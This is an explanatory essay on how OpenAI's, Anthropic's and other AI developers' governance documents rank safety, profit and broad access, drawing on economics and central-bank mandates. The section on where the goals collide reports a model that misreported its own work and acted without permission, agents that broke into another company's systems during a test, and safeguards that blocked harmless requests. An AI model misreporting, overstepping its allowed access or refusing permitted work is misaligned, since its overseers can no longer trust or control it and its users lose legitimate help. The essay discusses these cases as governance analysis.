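# How AI Developers' Governance Documents State and Rank Safety, Profit and Broad Access

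## What do AI developers' governance documents do, and why do their goals conflict?

A governance document is any text that sets a company's purpose or determines who can make which decisions. Those of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers matter more than most because several of these companies have promised in writing to serve humanity as a whole, keep powerful systems safe and spread the benefits widely, while raising very large sums from investors who expect a return. Spreading the benefits is usually called broad access, which can mean wide availability of AI systems, of research, or of the gains from them.

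Two companies supply most of the evidence. OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company through which OpenAI does business. The company is still private. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when a restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New investment since then has presumably diluted all three stakes.

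Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers (2026). Amazon owns around 14.7% and Alphabet, Google's parent, around 13.7%, according to the analysis of the share prospectus in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

### Which documents bind anyone

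Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies. The usual division of labour there looks roughly like this:

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state to come into existence | The corporation, its directors, officers and stockholders | The board proposes and stockholders vote; holders of a special share class may have a veto |
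| Bylaws, the internal rules on meetings, committees and officers | The same people | Stockholders, and usually the board acting alone |
| Stockholders' agreement or, in a limited liability company, operating agreement | The parties to it | The parties, by whatever majority the agreement sets |
| Public principles | As a rule, nobody in law | The company, at any time |
| Safety framework, a developer's published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs | Staff, as company policy | The company, by a procedure of its own choosing |

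The certificate ranks highest, and a bylaw that contradicts it has no effect. It is also the document that outsiders can most reliably read, since the state supplies copies on request. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes one such request, which also produced past versions. Willison (2026), a software developer, looked through certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and found that in 2021 Anthropic gave its purpose as developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." In the amended certificate of May 2026, the closing words are "for the long term benefit of humanity." The change is mild, and it would be hard to name a decision it would affect, but a purpose clause stays the same only as long as the people who can amend it agree to keep it.

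A rule can also move from one layer to another, which changes its force. A contractual promise, for example, lasts only until the parties agree to change it. In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents, which made it part of a contract with that round's investors. Two years later, the company turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust, and amended its certificate to create a class of stock that only the trust may hold and that lets it elect directors. OpenAI, by contrast, removed its limit on investors' returns. Investors had been entitled to a share of profits up to 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, until the 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

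Public principles are the easiest layer to misread, partly because "charter" has two meanings. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that the company published in 2018, whereas lawyers often use "charter" to mean a company's certificate of incorporation. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter while he was at OpenAI, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Employees may take such a statement very seriously and critics may quote it back at the company, but a stockholder cannot ordinarily sue to enforce it. A safety framework has more influence inside the company because it can determine whether a particular model is released. Outsiders can enforce the framework only where a statute or contract allows it.

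A prospectus is the disclosure a company makes to people who might buy its shares. Securities law punishes false statements in it but does not oblige the company to do what it hopes to do. Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also contains the warning that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

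### Directors and the people they answer to

A corporation acts through its board of directors, which chooses and supervises the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The executives hire everyone else and run the business. By default, stockholders alone elect the directors and may remove or sue them, as Anthropic explained when it announced its own, different arrangement. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, which gives them another reason to favor stockholders' interests.

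Stockholders who sue usually allege a breach of fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. Care requires directors to get the relevant information before deciding, and loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation, not in their own interest. Courts seldom second-guess a decision made in good faith by informed directors with no personal stake, so the duty governs how and for whom directors decide far more than what they decide. Whom a corporation serves depends on its legal form.

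A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a lot of money, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose and cannot hand it to its founders or directors. The directors owe their duty to that purpose. No stockholder can vote them out, and mainly the state attorney general can take them to court. Nonprofits also file public documents with the US tax authority every year, which, as Willison points out, Anthropic does not have to do. OpenAI's original design relied on this form. Its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, and according to Time, only this allowed them to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, although he was back within five days.

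An ordinary corporation belongs to its stockholders, and its directors owe a duty to the company and, through it, to the stockholders' financial interest. Lawyers dispute how far a board may favour other people at the stockholders' expense. This matters less in practice than one might expect, because a board can defend much safety spending as prudent for the company in the long run. It matters more when a decision costs the company money and helps only outsiders, and Anthropic's argument for changing the default starts with such decisions. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that cover their risks, but the general public has no contract with it. Economists call effects on such third parties externalities, and Anthropic expects default governance to serve the public worse as these effects grow. Regulation is meant to address them, as it does with pollution,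 but Anthropic argues that AI is moving too fast for the laws and norms that restrain other dangerous industries to have caught up.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its certificate. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic has described the balancing as "legal latitude" and CNA describes it as a requirement. Both descriptions seem fair, because directors must weigh all three interests but have wide freedom over how much weight to give each. Stockholders keep the power to elect and sue directors, so a company that wants someone to act for the public has to add another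 mechanism, as Anthropic did with its trust.

### Where the goals collide

Safety and profit conflict most visibly when a company has a model almost ready to sell. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and more prone to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously launched products for customers that it and Anthropic compete for.

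That looks like a real sacrifice, but an agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so it is unclear how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety alone. An episode from earlier that summer is closer to a clear sacrifice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* recounts that after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten its controls and held back certain larger training runs for longer. One large run restarted only on 28 August.

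Safety and broad access conflict when the same ability can help both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and gave it to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access, which Willison quotes, was that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. The partners were to find and repair flaws first, while everyone else, including honest security researchers outside the programme, had to wait.

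Anthropic has since softened the choice by offering one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a generally available version, Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On one test of scientific research, the safeguarded version scored 74.6% and the vetted-access version 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss is small for ordinary users but presumably much larger for people whose job is finding software flaws. When Anthropic launched an earlier pair of these models, it acknowledged that the safeguards also stopped harmless requests. OpenAI staggered access in a similar way with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI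 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days.

Access and profit conflict because these systems cost money to run and most users pay nothing. In December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve, according to company figures in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). OpenAI has responded with advertising, which its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January 2026 as a way to widen access. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users could refuse the ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing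 in money at an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August. That is about a fiftieth of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly described to investors that autumn. Other income, or investors' money, must still cover most of the cost of free use.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that it uses to produce output, widens access further. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without paying its developer. The developer also cannot take the weights back or stop others from removing the safeguards, so this kind of access conflicts with both profit and safety.

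These goals often support each other too. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so work on safety leads to commercial success. Anthropic adds that good safety research requires the most advanced models, which sales help to pay for, and that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. These claims are plausible, but they are also convenient for a company that sells models. Jan Leike, who left a senior safety post at OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Anthropic itself accepts that the goals diverge sharply in some decisions, and says it has a special governance structure because extreme events are possible.

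### What the text ranks, and who applies it

For those decisions, it matters what order of priority the governance documents set and who has the power to apply it. The order can differ even between companies of the same legal form. Anthropic's directors balance three interests, and the company warned investors that the board may not resolve conflicts in their favour. OpenAI Group's certificate sets a firmer rule, but only for safety and security issues. On these, its directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

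Control does not match ownership at either OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI Group at the restructuring, yet it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Amazon holds 1.92 billion Anthropic shares of a class that carries no ordinary vote. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders own a tenth of the company but control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and the trust, which has no economic stake, elects and removes a majority of the board. The Los Angeles Times commentary concluded that public shareholders have "zero voice," which is slightly too strong because their shares do carry votes, though never enough to defeat the founders.

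A decision can fit a governance document's rules without being a result of them. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the mission-only rule in its certificate, and the Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that oversees safety practices across the whole company. But the public explanation came from Jain, a member of the company's staff, and neither the board nor the committee appears in Mint's account. The rule may have shaped the decision, or managers may have reached it on their own under ordinary company policy.

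## In what ways can a document rank competing goals?

Two governance documents can put the same goal first and still lead to different decisions, because the form of a ranking matters as well as its order. An invented example makes this easy to see. A developer has finished a powerful model and has four options:

| Option | Profit | Chance of a serious accident | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: release to everyone | $400m | 1% | 200m |
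| B: sale to vetted customers | $250m | 0.4% | 1m |
| C: delay | $0 | 0.2% | none |
| D: limited free release | $100m | 0.45% | 50m |

The numbers are made up, and real estimates of accident risk would be far rougher. Delay still carries some risk because someone could steal the finished model. The free release earns a little from advertising.

The next table applies nine forms of ranking to this choice. P is profit, R is the chance of an accident, U is the number of users, and h is the cost of an accident in dollars.

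| Form | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal | Maximise P | A |
| Unranked list | Pursue high P, low R and high U | Any of the four |
| Balancing duty | Directors must weigh P, R and U | Any of the four |
| Weighted sum | Maximise P − hR | A, B or C, depending on h |
| Strict priority | Minimise R; if options tie, maximise P | C |
| Threshold rule | Require R ≤ 0.5%; then maximise P, or U | B, or D |
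| Limited-domain priority | Minimise R in safety decisions; maximise P in all others | C or A |
| Cap | Maximise P up to $200m; if options tie, minimise R | B |
| Procedural rule | A named person or body decides | Whatever that body prefers |

### Single goals, lists and balancing

Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded in 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", where superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people. The company has no other products to conflict with this goal. But the goal itself combines two, safety and superintelligence, and a system can achieve either without the other. The company also plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while safety "always remains ahead", which is a rather vague rule for trading the two off.

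A single goal can look like a list of goals. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment, but only as part of promoting the company's success for its shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argue that this "enlightened shareholder value" differs from ordinary shareholder value only in name. Under either standard, directors should treat workers well exactly when doing so pays in the long run. In the example, both standards lead to A unless the directors expect the company itself to bear much of the cost of an accident.

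A truly unranked list treats each goal as worth pursuing for its own sake. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, committed its members to "deliver value to all" their stakeholders, the people a company affects. Many US states similarly have statutes that let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders. Some, including New York's and Pennsylvania's, add that directors need not give priority to any interest.

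Such a list excludes very few options. Option A has the most profit and the most users, and option C has the lowest risk. Option B has more profit and less risk than option D, but D reaches fifty times as many people. A board could defend any of the four by pointing to a listed goal. The list would rule out an option only if another were at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

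A balancing duty adds an obligation to weigh the goals. Connecticut's statute provided that directors "shall consider" stakeholders' interests until the legislature changed "shall" to "may" in 2010. Bebchuk and Tallarita think the difference hardly matters in practice, because courts do not second-guess directors' business judgement and stakeholders usually have no right to sue. They seem right about outcomes, but perhaps not about procedure. A board that never asked about the risk of an accident would breach a duty to consider it, but a board that discussed the risk and then chose A probably would not. OpenAI Group and Anthropic both start from a balancing duty because they are public benefit corporations.

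The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout regarded this freedom as a merit. They wanted directors to mediate between shareholders, workers and others, and opposed any fixed criterion for doing so. Bebchuk and Tallarita object that without one, outsiders cannot tell whether directors have done this well. Directors must also decide which groups to consider. Of the 32 state statutes in force at the end of 2019, 31 listed employees and customers, but only 13 listed society and two listed the environment.

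### Weighted sums and the price of an accident

A weighted sum converts every goal into a common unit and adds the results. If the developer subtracts expected harm from profit, A is worth $400m − 0.01h and B is worth $250m − 0.004h, where h is the cost of an accident. Both are worth $150m when h is $25bn. A is best if h is below $25bn, B if it is between $25bn and $125bn, and C if it is above $125bn.

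A document that tells directors to weigh profit against expected harm, but doesn't state the cost of an accident, doesn't determine whether they should choose A or B. One honest analyst might put that cost at $10bn and another at $50bn, so whoever chooses the analyst or the assumptions in effect makes the decision.

Governance documents rarely contain explicit weights, so the best real example comes from a regulator. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, recounts how the Dutch competition authority assessed an agreement to close coal-fired power stations. The closures would have cost electricity consumers €75m a year. They would not have reduced emissions, because the number of permits in Europe's carbon market would have stayed the same. The authority estimated that the benefit would have been worth €30m if emissions had fallen, and it ruled against the agreement. The benefit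 would have matched the cost if the authority had valued each tonne two and a half times as highly. Tirole concludes that an agency must be given a carbon price before it can make such trade-offs.

Another, less obvious limit of weighted sums is that they cannot rank D first, whatever positive weights the developer gives profit, safety and access. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C the rest would match D's $100m and 50m users on average, but with a risk of 0.4% instead of 0.45%. That mix scores higher than D, so at least one of A and C must too. A board that prefers D because it does tolerably well on all three measures cannot justify the choice with a weighted sum of them, although a threshold rule can easily select D.

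### Strict priorities and thresholds

Under strict priority, a lower goal counts only when the options serve the higher goal equally well. If safety ranks first, the developer must choose C. The Business Roundtable used the language of strict priority in 1997, when it called serving shareholders "the paramount duty" of directors.

Risk is a continuous quantity, so two options almost never have exactly the same amount of it, and under strict priority the lower goals would almost never affect the decision. If engineers cut A's risk to 0.201% while keeping all its profit and users, strict priority would still require delay. A company that applied "safety first" literally would release a model only when releasing it was the safest option, and most companies that use the phrase presumably mean something weaker.

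Repairing the ranking by treating small differences as ties can make it circular. Suppose the developer ignores differences in risk of 0.2 percentage points or less and then chooses by access. B beats C because their risks count as equal and B has more users. D beats B for the same reason. But C beats D because its risk is 0.25 points lower. The winner therefore depends on the order in which the board compares them.

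A threshold rule avoids the circle by holding every option to the same fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5%, A drops out, and the choice is B if profit comes next or D if access does. Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities has roughly this form, but without a number. A number gives outsiders something to check, but it also creates new things to argue about. Extra safety below the limit has no value under the rule, and a small change in an estimate near the limit can rule an option out. If the staff revised D's risk from 0.45% to 0.51%, D would be excluded, and a manager who wanted A would have good reason to question the method behind the 1% estimate. A limit of 0.1% would exclude all four options, including delay, so a complete threshold rule must also cover the case where no option passes.

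### Rules that depend on the kind of decision or the decider

A document can also confine a priority to one class of decisions, as OpenAI Group's certificate does for safety and security issues. This lets lower-ranked goals influence ordinary business decisions while still protecting the higher goal where it matters most. In the example, the answer is C if the board treats the release as a safety decision, but A if it treats it as a product launch. People who agree on the ranking may therefore still disagree about who has the authority to classify a decision.

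A cap limits how much of one goal can count, as OpenAI's former ceiling on investors' returns did. Suppose investors receive the first $200m of profit and a charity gets the rest. A and B are then worth the same to investors, so the company can choose B for its safety, or A for its reach, without reducing their returns. Strict priority on a continuous measure lacks such ties, and a cap creates them only when both options would earn enough to reach it. With a ceiling of $500m, investors would still prefer A. OpenAI's ceiling of 100 times an investor's stake was probably too high to affect many individual decisions.

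The last form leaves the goals unranked and names who will rank them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) see this form at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company raises billions from profit-seeking investors and then lets "self-appointed individuals" decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to sacrifice so that its AI benefits humanity. In the example, a trustee who fears accidents would choose C, and one who cares about access might choose D. Both would have followed the rule.

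Procedural rules have an advantage in a field that changes quickly, because nobody can foresee every decision. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a founder who wanted to write the right choice into a certificate in advance would have to specify it for circumstances that are hard to describe. They think the alternative of appointing like-minded directors who choose their own successors works well in charitable foundations, where most decisions concern who should receive money. But they argue that in a business, where competence matters more than taste, it can leave nobody able to remove a bad board. Fried and Reiter offer a similar explanation for Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of investors remove the company's guardians.

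### Do several goals amount to none?

The best-known argument against multiple goals is in the economist Michael Jensen's *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). Jensen argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager with several goals and no rule for trading one off against another therefore has no basis for a reasoned choice and can defend almost any decision afterwards. He concluded that a company should measure success only by its long-run market value, and should treat workers and customers well as a means to it. He thought that dealing with harms not reflected in market prices was mainly the job of governments.

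The unranked list supports the first half of this argument, since it permits all four options. But Jensen's logic requires a complete rule for choosing, and profit is only one such rule. A rule that limits risk to 0.5% and then maximizes profit permits only B, so a manager who released the model to everyone would clearly have broken it. The objection is therefore strong against unranked lists and balancing duties, but it doesn't apply to weighted sums and threshold rules as long as their weights and limits are specified.

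To get from one criterion to market value, Jensen must also assume that owners want only money or can use it to fix whatever harm the company does. Milton Friedman defended something close to this in 1970. He argued that shareholders could make any charitable gift themselves, so the company may as well pay them the cash. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity but not where profit and harm are technically inseparable. Their example is a retailer of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who dislike mass shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be cheaper not to sell the magazines. The point applies well to AI, because the extra $150m that A earns over B could not undo a serious accident.

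Hart and Zingales then build a model in which each investor gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 and 1. A "dirty" action earns more than a "clean" one but causes damage d. When investors feel responsible for the choice, they value the dirty action at its profit minus λd, and so prefer the clean one when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d.

If an accident in the invented example would cost $50bn, A causes $300m more expected harm than B, because its risk is 0.6 percentage points higher, and earns $150m more. An investor whose λ is above one half would vote for B. The best reply to Jensen is that such an investor has a definite objective despite having several concerns, and that shareholders themselves may want the company to pursue more than its market value.

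Hart and Zingales show how a takeover could defeat shareholders' wishes. Suppose a clean company is worth $100m but would be worth $150m if run dirty, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120m. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and accepts, even if most of them would have voted against the change. No bidder has a reason to do the opposite, because that would mean paying $150m for a company and making it worth $100m. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They add that American law has since made such takeovers much harder, and recommend letting shareholders vote on company policy.

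Later events fit the claim that some investors want more than money. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a sharp rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value. This evidence does not measure λ, especially among people who buy shares in AI companies. Shareholders may also not be the main source of pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced their shareholders' power but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders", the scarce engineers and large technology suppliers who hold stakes in future profits and are hard to replace. A shareholder vote would do little to limit their influence.

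### Goals that nobody can measure

Jensen's argument about accountability is stronger. Market value can be observed every day, unlike the probability of a serious accident. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain what happens when one person has some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are hard to measure. For example, if teachers were paid according to pupils' test scores, they would work harder on whatever the tests covered and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, so a flat salary might be better.

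In the model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on each measure of performance. The best contract makes the following as large as possible:

benefit of effort − cost of effort − ½rα²σ²

This version covers a single measure. The last term is the cost of exposing a worker with risk aversion r to a measure with random error σ², so a noisy measure makes a bonus expensive. When a worker has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, a bonus for that task also draws attention away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that the case for rewarding any task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

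Accident risk is close to the worst case. In the example, A ends without an accident 99 times in 100 and B 99.6 times in 100. After one release, the manager who chose A will almost always look as careful as the one who chose B, and will have made $150m more. If bonuses or shares reward profit, managers will have a strong incentive to choose A even when the document puts safety first.

Two remedies follow from the same model. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting competing activities, and restrictions work better when performance is hard to assess, which favours a fixed risk limit over a safety bonus. The employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, which supports having safety staff whose pay does not depend on sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for the general theory from studies of electronics firms, which tend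 to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when parts of the job are hard to measure. Whether AI developers respond in the same way is untested.

A related theory deals with people who work for reputation more than for bonuses. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) models officials in government agencies who want to impress outsiders, including future employers. Having several missions weakens their incentives, roughly because good results on any one mission then reveal less about an official's ability. "Fuzzy missions", where outsiders do not know which goal the agency is pursuing, weaken incentives further. Tirole later summed up the result as "grasp all, lose all". He also warned of "mission substitution", in which an agency neglects its core task for a newer one that matters more to politicians with influence over its leaders'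 careers.

This theory supports narrow mandates like those of many central banks, but it only partly applies to companies. Tirole suspects that companies can handle several goals better than agencies, since managers have money at stake and a board watches them, though he admits that there is very little evidence either way. Outsiders can also track an AI developer's revenue very easily, so the developer is more likely to drift towards that goal than to put less effort into all its goals. Tirole grants that an agency may do well to go beyond a narrow remit in an unforeseen crisis, and AI developers can expect more surprises than most organisations.

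The 2019 Business Roundtable statement let economists see what a promise that doesn't rank its goals does in practice. Its American signatories led companies worth more than $11 trillion, over a third of the US stock market. According to *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020), a summary of Bebchuk and Tallarita's study, the chief executives generally signed without their boards' approval. The study attributes this to the executives not seeing the statement as a commitment to change much. About 70% of the American companies that joined were incorporated in Delaware. Leo Strine, then the state's chief justice, had written in 2015 that directors there must make stockholder welfare "their sole end".

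In a Wall Street Journal article, *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that corporate leaders would protect other groups only where this did not hurt the share price. The missing board approvals are only indirect evidence for that, since a chief executive might have thought the company already met the promise. But they do show that a company can sign an unranked list of goals after doing very little. A board asked to adopt a 0.5% risk limit would at least have to find out which of the company's products exceeded it.

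## How do central banks, state-owned companies and foundation-owned firms rank their goals?

Many older institutions have worked under several written goals for decades. Central banks are the easiest to compare, because three of the largest pursue much the same goals under laws that rank them differently. Central banks work mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. Raising the rate slows price rises but usually reduces employment for a while, so low inflation and high employment can conflict.

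The key words below come from *Article 127* of the EU treaty, the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, and section 11 of the Bank of England Act 1998, under the heading *Role of the Bank*.

| Central bank | Key words | Order | Who sets the inflation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Price stability is the "primary objective"; support for other economic policies is "without prejudice" to it | Prices first | The bank: 2% |
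| US Federal Reserve | "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" | None | The bank: 2% |
| Bank of England | "to maintain price stability" and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy | Prices first | The Treasury: 2% |

### Ranked and unranked mandates in practice

Read literally, the British wording gives price stability strict priority. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, explain that the Bank should consider the government's other aims only when two measures maintain price stability equally well. Employment would then have almost no influence on the Bank's decisions.

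Employment matters more than this suggests, partly because the Act sets no deadline for returning inflation to target, so the Bank can do it gradually and avoid a deep recession. The target is also symmetric, meaning inflation of 1% is as much a miss as inflation of 3%, so the Bank has no reason to push inflation below target at the expense of jobs. The wording still puzzled legislators, and in 1999 a House of Lords committee asked the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, for a definitive statement of what "subject to that" meant but never got one. Gordon Brown, who was Chancellor when the law passed, later wrote that he had wanted two equal goals but that lawyers had advised him it was too difficult.

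The Federal Reserve started with unranked goals but has moved towards the same position. Its *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) commits it to a "balanced approach" when its goals conflict, which considers how far inflation and employment are from their goals and how long each would take to return. But the statement defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain "in a context of price stability", so the inflation goal partly determines what the employment goal means. It sets no number for employment because the maximum can't be measured directly and changes over time. Salib and Ghazaleh note that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2012 that ranked and unranked mandates had converged in practice.

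Britain differs more clearly in who sets the inflation target. According to HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025), the Treasury must define price stability at least once a year. Salib and Ghazaleh argue that the Treasury could not use this power to set an unreasonably high target or to make employment an equal goal, because either would contradict the Act.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. The letter must give the reasons for the miss, the Bank's response, the time it expects to need and the trade-off it has made between inflation and output, according to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*. The governor must write again after three months if the miss continues. The Bank of England (2026) sent one such letter after inflation reached 3.3%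 in March 2026. The letter carries no penalty, but the Bank must explain in it a trade-off that a company's board could keep private.

### Did the order matter when inflation rose?

Prices began to rise quickly in all three economies in 2021. The Bank of England raised its rate first, to 0.25% in December, when it expected inflation to reach 6% (Euronews, 2021). The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022 (Brookings, *What lessons from the inflation of the 2020s should the Federal Reserve*). The ECB followed in July with its first increase since 2011 (Reuters, *Britain lifts rates by most since 1995, latest to deliver aggressive hikes*, 2022). So the two banks with ranked mandates were the first and the last to act. British inflation still peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 (Gulliver-Needham, *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target*). But Britain and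 the euro area were more exposed to energy prices than the United States, so peak inflation is weak evidence about the mandates.

De Fiore, Mojon and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary policy frameworks away from the ELB*, compared six advanced economies and found that their interest rate increases were "highly synchronised". Apart from Japan's, which raised rates much later, the central banks typically started about 12 months after inflation passed 2% and had rates above 4% after six quarters. A note from SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, reports that banks with an inflation target generally raised rates earlier and in larger steps than those without one, though inflation then fell at a similar pace in both groups.

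A change of emphasis within one central bank seems to have mattered more than the differences between the three laws. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new policy framework that put more weight on employment. The next month it promised to keep rates near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately. Inflation had met its condition by mid-2021. Officials expected employment to meet its condition soon, but they waited until it did before raising rates.

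Romer and Romer (2024) read the minutes, speeches and official statements from the period and concluded, in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, that the stronger employment goal played a crucial role in the delay. The promise contained an escape clause for emerging risks, but the committee never used it. Eggertsson and Kohn, in *The inflation surge of the 2020s*, also hold the framework partly responsible. Unlike Romer and Romer, they give a major role to the framework's plan to make up for past low inflation with a period of higher inflation.

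Congress had not changed the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. The ranking that affected interest rates was in a statement the committee had written for itself and could rewrite. The 2026 version no longer includes the plan to make up for low inflation. How much damage the delay did is less clear. In De Fiore and colleagues' simulations, a more aggressive rule would have lowered inflation only slightly and caused a larger loss of output.

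The underlying trade-off is a weighted sum. In a standard model, a central bank tries to minimise

π² + λy²,

where π is the gap between inflation and its target, y is the gap between output and its sustainable level, and λ is the weight on output. Prices follow π = κy + ε, where ε is a shock such as a jump in oil prices and κ is the effect of output on inflation. If people expect inflation to return to target, the best the bank can do is

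π = ελ / (λ + κ²).

Strict priority for prices means λ = 0, so the bank cancels the shock entirely, regardless of the effect on output. *Balancing Act or Policy Pitfall?* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2025) uses λ = 0.048 for flexible inflation targeting and λ = 1.042 for a mandate that includes employment. With an illustrative κ of 0.3, a bank using the first weight lets about 35% of the shock through to inflation, and a bank using the second lets through about 92%. Two banks whose mandates rank their goals in the same words could therefore behave very differently if their committees had different weights in mind.

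Garriga and Rodriguez also looked for this effect in data on 176 countries from 1985 to 2023. They estimate that adding an employment goal raised inflation by about eight percentage points, with no lasting fall in unemployment. That estimate deserves little weight, because standard statistical tests on the same data found no significant effect, and the method that concentrates on countries that kept the goal has only five of them. The five include Argentina, which has a long history of high inflation, and New Zealand, even though it dropped its employment goal in 2023. The study also counts Britain's ranked mandate as a dual one, so it tests whether the law includes an employment goal, not whether ranking that goal second helps. Inflation falls as the weight on employment rises in the study's published formula, which contradicts its conclusion, although the standard version above supports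 it.

The evidence therefore gives more support to a public number and a duty to explain misses than to the order of the words.

### State-owned companies and the cost of public goals

Ranking goals is harder for a state-owned railway or power company than for a central bank. The government that owns the company may want dividends, cheap services, jobs in poor regions and lower emissions, and it may want different things after an election. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* in 2024. Under the guidelines, each government chooses its own goals but should explain why it owns a company and publish any public-policy goals the company must pursue.

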